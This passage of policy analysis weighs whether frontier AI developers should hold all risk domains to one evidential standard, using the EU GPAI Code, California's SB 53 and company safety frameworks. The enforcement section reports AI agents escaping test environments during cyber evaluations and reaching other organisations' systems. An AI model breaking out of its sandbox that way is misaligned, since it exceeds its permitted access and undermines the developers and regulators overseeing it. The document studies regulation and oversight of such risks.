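The burden of proof is the most substantial entry. A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so on paper an inconclusive result blocks the model in every domain. But the signatory makes this determination itself. The AI Office does not approve the model in advance, since it receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

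The third premise is the weak one, because risks can go through the same procedure and still be held to different standards of evidence. A signatory can put biology and manipulation through identical steps, then clear a model for biology at 99% confidence and for manipulation at 90%. It would have to justify both choices, including the safety margins, in its report to the AI Office, but no measure forbids the difference. Article 56 of the Act, on which recital (c) relies, points towards such differences, because it calls for assessments that consider the severity and probability of each risk and the particular challenges of tackling it.

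Even if the chapter did set a common level, companies could exceed it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice, so a company could demand more than the minimum in biology alone and still comply.

Measure 4.1 gives better textual support for uniformity, because it requires signatories to judge whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. Four risks that are each tolerable may be intolerable together. If each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the four were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 8%. To judge the total, a signatory has to put the risks on a common scale, because it can't add "moderate" to "1–3%". This supports using the same units for every estimate. It doesn't require equal confidence in each, although the total is hard to interpret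 if the confidence in any estimate is unknown.

The Code does set one standard of proof for every harm in its rules on serious incidents. A signatory must report an incident if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. The same words apply to the disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Only the deadlines differ: two days for infrastructure, five for a breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest. The courts reached roughly the same arrangement, with one standard for the finding and a response that varies. But the Code's standard is low, which suits reports, where a false alarm creates some paperwork, and would not suit a decision to release a model.

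### Manipulation after the Code

The list affects manipulation most, because some developers had stopped treating it like the other risks. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework, but as a signatory it must define measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, based at least partly on what its models can do. The usage rules it now relies on cannot meet that requirement alone. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

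By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's policy, in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared.

Outsiders may not be able to tell how each signatory has handled the problem. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks but publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The framework OpenAI gave the AI Office may therefore include a tier for manipulation that its public framework lacks.

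A measurable tier for manipulation is not hard to write. Testers could have people discuss a question with a model and count how many change their minds. The difficulty is external validity, because the chapter defines the risk as strategic distortion that affects large populations or powerful decision-makers, often over several exchanges and without their noticing. A study participant may change her mind because she heard a good argument. The signatory would therefore have to argue that the measured persuasion indicates harm, much as a biology tester has to argue that an exam score indicates what would happen in a laboratory.

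Companies and the AI Office discuss such matters in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to make the Code's application coherent. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement the tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could help most with manipulation, since a company can watch for influence campaigns among its users and intervene while they are small. It would help least with biological weapons, where the first clear evidence from use might be an outbreak. If signatories come to rely on usage data where it is informative, the same procedure will produce different kinds of evidence for different risks, which would make a common percentage even harder to apply.

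### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later for new models. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before the rules took effect. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they adhere to the Code, according to its *General FAQ*.

The first test came when AI agents escaped during cyber evaluations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security,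 outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the escapes happened during tests. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Code's signatories have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, but the dispute leaves it unclear how much of that commitment the Commission can enforce.

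Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and a formal investigation as a possible later one, although several outlets had called the October requests an investigation. Hardwareluxx had reported in October that there was still no infringement finding or fine.

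The known questions concern whether companies used outside evaluators, how they monitor their models and what went wrong. These are matters of procedure, and the same procedural rules already cover all four risks. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet challenged a signatory's safety margin or judgement of acceptable risk, so nobody can say whether it would accept a laxer margin for manipulation than for biology. The escapes might prompt it to ask, because they fall under both cyber offence and loss of control, for which the companies may have set different margins.

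### Consistency in European and trade law

Supporters of a uniform standard could also point to a wider legal preference for consistency outside the Code. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, on which the Commission published a communication in February 2000. The Commission advised regulators to avoid discrimination, which means treating comparable situations alike and different situations differently unless there are objective grounds to do otherwise. It also said that precautionary measures should be similar in scope and nature to those already taken in equivalent areas where the science is complete.

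Both principles depend on what counts as comparable or equivalent. They would count against a regulator that was strict about one biological agent and lax about another just as dangerous, but they do not establish that biological risks are equivalent to manipulation risks. The communication explicitly accepted that the burden of proof varies between products. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them, while for many other products the authorities must show that a product is dangerous. The Commission saw no need for a single rule and proposed deciding case by case whether to shift the burden to the producer.

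International trade law has a more specific rule in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). The agreement lets each government choose its own level of protection, but Article 5.5 requires governments to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels they choose in different situations, if those distinctions result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body explained that this doesn't require perfect consistency, since governments face different risks at different times and often deal with them one by one.

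The Appellate Body ruled against Australia under the article in 1998. Australia had banned imports of uncooked Canadian salmon because it might carry fish diseases, but it allowed frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk, and it could not justify the difference. The Appellate Body treated two situations as comparable if they involved the same or a similar disease, or similar biological and economic consequences.

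By that test, most pairs of AI risks are not comparable. A released pathogen and an influence campaign have different causes and do different kinds of damage. Cyber offence and loss of control are more comparable, because a model that breaks into a hospital's network on a criminal's orders and one that does so unprompted may do the same harm to the same patients. Under a rule like Article 5.5, a regulator would have to explain why it tolerated more of that harm from one source than from the other.

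Article 5.5 compares levels of protection, which are closer to tolerated harm than to strength of proof. As the previous section showed, keeping expected harm equal requires different levels of confidence when the harms differ in size. So if biology and manipulation were comparable at all, a regulator that demanded 95% confidence in both would be tolerating more expected harm in biology, and would have to justify that distinction.

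## The argument from legibility to regulators

Officials who supervise AI developers work mainly from documents that the developers write. Someone at the AI Office may read in one report that a model is below the threshold for biology, for cyber offence and for loss of control, and must then decide which of these claims to look into. According to the argument from legibility, she can decide this sensibly only if all three claims mean the same thing. The argument runs:

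- Regulators must act on reports that they cannot redo.
- They can do so only if "below threshold" means the same in every domain.
- If each domain has its own evidential standard, "below threshold" means something different in each.
- So one standard for every domain is better.

The conclusion needs the further premise that what regulators gain in understanding outweighs the extra expected cost of a standard that is wrong for some domains. The cost rule can be used to estimate that extra cost, but the gain in understanding is much harder to quantify.

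### What regulators can check

The AI Office receives a report on each of the most capable models at about the time the model goes on sale. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and send a state agency summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

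To comply with the California law, Anthropic wrote a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that one critic, Nathan Calvin, considers the second policy weaker because nothing in it binds the company's internal use of its models. An official who wants to know what "below threshold" means at Anthropic therefore has to read both policies.

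The AI Act lets the Commission test models itself, so the AI Office's main obstacles to redoing a developer's work are staff, money and time. That work is easiest to redo in cyber offence. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Anthropic tested it on 1,829 publicly known software flaws. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An agency with access to the model could run much the same test, and the UK's AI Security Institute did test the model before release.

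Evidence about biology is harder for regulators to check. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination*, points out that much of the evidence Anthropic published on the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, came from human-intensive evaluations. To repeat them, an agency would have to find and pay its own experts.

In the AI research risk domain, most of the evidence exists only inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model.

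Later that year Anthropic gave METR far more access, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right choice. Seeing the redacted evidence did not settle the matter for METR either, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

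The first premise is therefore true, though more so for AI research than for cyber offence. That difference is a problem for the argument, because an official who can check some claims much more easily than others has a reason to ask for stronger proof where she can check least, and so to set different standards.

### Thresholds and verdicts in each domain

The table below lists the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the main evidence for each, and one verdict the company reached. The verdicts on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are from 2025, and the rest are from 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind cyber thresholds follow the wording collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The Anthropic entries draw on the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and on two commentaries on the Mythos 5.2 card, Zvi Mowshowitz's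 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Domain | Developer | Capability threshold | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic | CB-2: can replace the rare specialists needed for a new kind of weapon | Expert teams working with the model; automated tests | Mythos 5.2: not crossed |
| | OpenAI | High: can help a novice make a known weapon | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests; expert probing | ChatGPT agent: treated as High as a precaution |
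| | Google DeepMind | Helps actors with modest resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Knowledge tests; expert probing | Gemini 3 Pro: not reached |
| Cyber offence | Anthropic | Tier 2: runs whole operations alone and develops new ways to attack | Tests of finding and exploiting flaws | Mythos 5.2: not triggered |
| | OpenAI | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Successive rounds of evaluation | Astra: "cannot rule out", then met |
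| | Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Hacking challenges | Gemini 3 Pro: not reached, but past an early-warning level |
| Loss of control: AI research | Anthropic | Doubles the pace of AI progress | Trend in capability scores; staff judgement; outside review | Mythos 5.2: not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| | OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer | Research engineering tasks | GPT-5: not reached |
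| | Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI progress | Research engineering tasks | Gemini 3 Pro: not reached |
| Loss of control: misaligned behaviour | Anthropic | Heavy reliance, wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Behavioural tests; monitoring; a chain of argued claims | Mythos 5.2: risk "low" |
| Manipulation | Anthropic | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Simulated influence campaigns | Opus 5.5: compared with earlier models only |
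| | OpenAI | None since 2025 | Usage rules and investigations instead | None |
| | Google DeepMind | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Studies of belief change | Gemini 3 Pro: not reached |

Anthropic's thresholds measure different things. CB-2 describes an ability that somebody could gain from the model, the research threshold describes the speed of progress across the company's models, and the verdict on misaligned behaviour describes how much risk remains. A single standard of evidence can't remove this difficulty, because even if Anthropic were exactly 95% sure of each claim, an official would still be comparing an ability, a speed and a risk.

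Google DeepMind comes closest to a common threshold, since it defines its thresholds in three domains partly by added expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which depend on what the model can do, so the same ability could count as High at OpenAI without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

### Different standards or different facts

The verdicts in the table are worded in different ways. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" for Astra's cyber capability, which describes similar evidence at a higher level of danger. In both cases, OpenAI said it had not shown that its model was below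 the threshold.

Anthropic used the wording of a "ruling in" policy when it reported that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

The figures for Mythos 5.2 make it hard to believe that the wording differs because Anthropic's models were nowhere near the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a central estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as the baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the trend, the result was 2 or more. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its use of the model did not double the pace of its research. Mowshowitz, who agreed with the company about biology, objected that nobody can rule out a factor of 2 from such numbers.

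Under the cost rule, if the probability of a true doubling were 32%, treating the threshold as not met would be justified only if missing a doubling were less than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. The 32% is rough, because refitting a trend doesn't show whether the scores measure the right thing, and the policy also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Still, few people would accept a ratio close to 2:1 for biological weapons.

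Anthropic did use a different burden of proof in biology. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so. Anthropic therefore had inconclusive evidence in two domains and resolved the doubt in opposite ways. This is good evidence of different standards, but the standard may have changed with time as well as with the domain. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and *Section 2*, which summarizes part of the first system card to follow the new version, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk.

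Two verdicts can also conflict because they are about different questions. On 10 November 2026, the day after Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 card, it disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the research threshold. The filing based this "on what we expect from future models", while the card dealt with one existing model. The policy covers both cases, because the threshold applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling, defined as two years' worth of baseline progress in one. Zinner points out that both documents can be true. But an official who had read only the card would have thought the company was still below the threshold.

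The wording can also depend on the audience. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

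Sometimes the facts do explain a change of label, but an official still has to guess how far apart the two labels are. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also grades its claims in words. It concludes that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion can reasonably be stronger than each of its supports if they are at least partly independent, but without numbers nobody outside the company can check how much independence it assumed.

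These cases support part of the argument. A reader who finds "cannot rule out" in one place and "do not show" in another can't tell from the words whether the model, the standard or the question has changed. But if the developer stated its standard each time, she could tell, even when the standard varied.

### How much the frameworks reveal

Two comparative studies suggest that regulators would struggle even within a single domain. METR looked for common elements in twelve published safety policies. By its count, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, nine specified how often to evaluate models, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism. "Below threshold" has no meaning in any domain under the three policies without capability thresholds.

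METR recorded whether an element was present. The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded how fully each company had committed. The nonprofit SaferAI drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, applied them to twelve frameworks, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest total at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would reach 54%.

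The scores involve judgement and measure what companies promise rather than what they do, but the pattern is still informative. The best available practice reached 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, where an evidential standard belongs. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. If a developer used "acceptable" in the same undefined sense for all four risks, its standard would arguably be uniform, but an official would learn nothing from it.

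McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, meant to make the results easier to read. A report that follows it covers the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, which model version and safeguards they used, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, and how people performed on the same test. It also gives the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and vouch for it.

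One of these items applies directly to the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on scientific problems. None of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz accepted this conclusion and asked what higher number would have changed it, and he asked the same about cyber offence. If Anthropic had stated that number before the test, an official could have seen how close the model came to it.

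STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. A developer could therefore follow it fully while requiring 99% confidence in biology and 80% in cyber offence, provided it disclosed both. McCaslin and colleagues started with biology partly because thresholds seemed more agreed upon in that field, and they expect the checklist to extend easily to cyber offence and AI research. This is plausible for cyber offence, where most of the evidence still comes from benchmarks. But the AI research verdicts now rely on a staff survey and a trend line, and a question about the number of test items reveals little about either.

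### Why shared conventions might matter

Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether standards of evidence should vary with what is at stake. Richard Rudner argued that they should in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In Rudner's view, how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The cost rule is a formal version of this idea, and an advocate of domain-specific standards could adopt Rudner's argument as it stands.

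Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will bear the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on limited evidence. His answer seems right, but a reported probability still gives a regulator more information than a verdict alone.

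Torsten Wilholt's *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) gives the best philosophical support for the legibility argument. Someone who relies on another scientist's result has to trust how that scientist balanced false positives against false negatives. She usually can't see that balance, and no single balance is correct for all of science. A laboratory can also make both errors rarer by calling more results inconclusive, but inconclusive results are less useful. According to Wilholt, research communities solve this problem with shared conventions. A convention such as the 5% level of statistical significance is partly arbitrary, but it is valuable because everyone knows it and can see when somebody departs from it.

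His earlier paper, *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009), shows what happens otherwise. Some studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like oestrogen, reported no harmful effect at low doses, but they used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. Anyone who read only "no effect found" would have been misled. An AI developer could do something similar by testing a model with poor tools, and a regulator who knew the convention would have grounds to object.

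But scientific conventions differ between fields. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million experiments, while much of medicine uses a threshold of one in 20. This misleads few people, because each field's readers know its convention. Wilholt's reasoning therefore favours a fixed, public standard that every developer follows within a domain, but it gives much less support to using the same standard for biology and manipulation.

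Stephen John's *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015) appears to go further. It discusses research on neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. A public statement about them reaches farmers, beekeepers, officials and campaigners, and an error would affect each group very differently. If scientists adjusted their standard to suit one group, they would mislead the others, so John recommends that public claims meet a fixed standard, high enough that even the most cautious listener can rely on them.

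This reasoning applies to system cards, which are public and read by customers, investors and several governments. It applies less well to a report to a regulator. John addresses the problem of one finding with many audiences, whereas the legibility argument concerns many findings and one audience, which can tell developers how serious it considers each error. A high standard for every public statement would also delay warnings. If OpenAI had waited for strong evidence before saying anything about Astra, nobody outside the company would have heard in August that it could not rule out Critical capability.

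### One definition of catastrophe

American legislators have already set a single threshold of harm across domains, which applies whether the cause is a pathogen or a cyberattack. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both concern catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

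This threshold gives officials a common unit for severity, and so part of a common measure of tolerated harm. Taken literally, it equates one death or serious injury with about $20 million of damage. Because it sets only a minimum, it puts an attack that injures 51 people in the same category as a pandemic that kills millions.

SB 53's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or how sure a developer must be that the risk is absent. Each developer still sets its own capability thresholds. Two developers assessing the risk of 50 deaths could disagree about whether a 1% chance is material, and one developer could judge that chance differently in biology and in cyber offence.

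The California definition mostly excludes manipulation. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and models that escape their developer's or user's control. An influence campaign that changed an election would probably not qualify. The shared definition covers roughly three of the Code's four risks, so the same company may describe different sets of dangers to officials in Sacramento and Brussels.

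### Would a stated standard do as well?

Legibility may require only that developers disclose their standards. Suppose that the probability of danger is 0.5% in biology, 4% in cyber offence and 9% in manipulation (the figures are invented). If the developer applies a 5% limit in every domain, a regulator learns that the model is below the limit in biology and cyber offence, but not that danger is eight times as likely in cyber offence as in biology. If the developer instead sets limits of 1%, 5% and 10% and doesn't disclose them, she learns only that the model is below all three. If it does disclose them, she knows that the probability in biology is under 1%, which is more than she learned from the uniform limit. Publishing the three probabilities would give her more information than either kind of limit.

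The second premise is therefore too strong. Officials can act on claims that mean different things as long as they know what each one means.

Disclosure has its own weakness, since people misread stated probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses one vocabulary for every topic, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In a 2009 study by David Budescu and colleagues, readers took the panel's terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. A regulator's staff would presumably do better with practice, but one standard is still easier to remember than several, which was part of Justice Rothstein's reason for keeping a single civil standard in Canada.

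Nearly all of the gain in legibility comes from making companies use the same standard within each domain. If all 21 signatories of the Code had models in the relevant class, and each set its own standard for each of the four risks, the AI Office would have 84 standards to keep track of. If the AI Office set one standard per risk for everyone, it would have four. Going from four to one would save officials little effort, and only that step requires biology and manipulation to have the same standard.

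A common label may also do harm by making unlike things seem comparable. Credit rating agencies long used the same letters for American municipal and corporate bonds, although municipal bonds defaulted far less often. Even those with a middling grade from Moody's had a better record than corporate bonds with its highest grade, so investors who trusted the letters misjudged the risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required agencies to define their symbols and use each one consistently for every type of security, but it also allowed them to use different sets of symbols for different types.

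AI developers could make the same mistake with "95% confidence". In cyber offence, the figure might be based on hundreds of automated runs against realistic targets, while in manipulation it might be based on a survey in which people changed their minds about something that mattered little to them. An official who saw the same figure for both could reasonably think the two claims were equally well supported. A different term for the second would serve her better, because it would at least prompt her to ask what it meant.

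## The argument from strategic reclassification

Credit ratings misled investors even though nobody moved a bond from one scale to the other. A developer whose models face different tests in different risk domains might make such a move with its own findings. Strategic reclassification means placing a finding, capability or model in the category with the weaker test in order to avoid the stricter one. The argument that a uniform standard prevents it runs:

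- Developers gain when a weaker test applies to their model.
- The boundaries between domains leave developers some discretion over which test applies.
- If every domain has the same evidential standard, the choice of domain brings no gain.
- So one standard for every domain is better.

Like the argument from legibility, this one needs a further premise, that the reclassification a uniform standard prevents would do more damage than the wrong decisions the standard causes.

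### Incentive and discretion

Developers have an incentive to prefer the weaker test because a needless restriction loses them sales and time, while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer bears all the loss from a false positive but only a tenth of the harm from a false negative. If a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive for society, it is 9.9 times as bad for the developer. Society then does better to restrict a model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1%, but the developer does better to restrict it only when the chance is above about 9%. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous in biology, a regulator with a 1% threshold would stop a release that the developer prefers. If the developer could have the same evidence judged as cyber offence, at a threshold of 25%, the release would go ahead.

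Other incentives work against this. Companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and announcing a dangerous capability also advertises how strong the model is. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, and Anthropic gave Opus 4 safeguards that it wasn't sure the model needed. So the first premise is true as a tendency, but it doesn't predict what a company will do in a given case.

The second premise is easier to establish. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and it reaches its verdicts by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company's leaders can then accept or reject its recommendation. Most developers qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk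 Management* lists strategic misclassification as an unsolved problem, mainly in relation to legal categories. Companies may try to game the definitions of these categories to lighten their duties, and general-purpose models make this easier because they don't fit neatly into any one category.

### Four moves

Reclassification can take four forms, which need different remedies.

- Relabelling a finding: the developer counts a test result or an incident in another domain and leaves the domains as they are.
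- Redrawing a category: the developer splits, merges or redefines domains, so that some capabilities end up under a different test.
- Dropping a category: the developer removes a domain from its framework, so that no capability threshold applies there.
- Changing the baseline: the developer keeps the domain and the threshold but measures added risk against something else, such as its previous model instead of the world before such models existed.

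A company can have good reasons for any of them. Outsiders can rarely see a company's motive, but they can compare what it did with the reason it gave.

OpenAI revised its risk categories in April 2025. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The revised version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of model autonomy. The other parts of model autonomy, long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive without human help, became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but for which it sets no High or Critical level. OpenAI said the threat models for these were not mature enough.

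OpenAI also reclassified nuclear and radiological capabilities as a research category. It reasoned that a weapon requires fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can study the risk fully without classified information. Both reasons are sensible, but OpenAI's criteria require a tracked risk to be measurable, so a domain can lose its thresholds because evidence about it is hard to get.

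Baselines differ even within one framework. OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its effect on AI research against what the company's researchers could do in 2024. A fixed date stops the baseline from shifting with each release. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles an attacker's chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by half compared with the one before. No model crosses the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the second new model crosses it when compared with a fixed starting point, because the attacker's chance is by then 2.25 times the original. By the fourth, it is about five times.

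*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind removed the fixed dates from its threshold for AI research. The threshold had referred to substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, "from 2020–2024 rates". It now refers to "historical rates", although the announcement of the new version described the thresholds as sharper. The new wording could still mean 2020–2024, but it could also come to include years in which AI was already speeding up research.

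OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. This changes the baseline from a world without such models to a world that already has one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Because of the announcement, outsiders would at least know that the baseline had moved.

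### OpenAI and persuasion

The same revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI listed openly in its change log. OpenAI said that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content, which it supports. It also said that the framework covers only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria.

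OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion from its tracked risks is defensible under its own criteria. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. An influence campaign usually takes weeks or months, which gives the company time to stop it. But OpenAI published the criteria in the same document in which it applied them to persuasion, so we can't tell from it whether the company chose the criteria before making the decision. OpenAI did say that it had drawn partly on the framework of Meta, a competitor.

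Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter or cover it in its usage rules. Either way, OpenAI now relies on a different kind of evidence. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do before anyone has misused it, whereas misuse investigations start with something a user has already done.

A uniform standard of evidence would not have prevented OpenAI from removing persuasion, because such a standard applies only to the domains on the list. If OpenAI had required 95% confidence in all four of its original categories, it could still have removed persuasion and applied the same standard to the other three.

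While OpenAI was shortening its list of risk domains, several other developers added harmful manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication to theirs in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A minority of developers also cover risks such as large-scale discrimination.

### Anthropic and cyber offence

Anthropic never had a finished cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its October 2024 rewrite listed cyber operations among the capabilities that "require significant investigation", as the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described the danger in some detail, including new exploit chains and network intrusions that are hard to detect, but said that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. Version 3.0 left the category out in February 2026, and Anterola and colleagues observe that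 Anthropic did so without resolving what it had deferred. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still had no cyber threshold.

In version 3.0, Anthropic said it wanted the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it would meet broader legal duties in separate documents. It did not connect this reason to cyber offence. The May 2025 version had also committed Anthropic to keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and cyber operations were on that list. Zhu found that Anthropic's published account of the revision never mentions dropping that commitment.

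Anthropic moved cyber offence out of the policy it wrote for itself and into one of the separate documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for a regulator. It describes the framework as setting out how it assesses and reduces risks from cyber offence and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company evidently still regarded cyber offence as a catastrophic risk. In June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for all frontier developers, offensive cyber operations were one of the four risk categories, beside biological weapons and loss of control.

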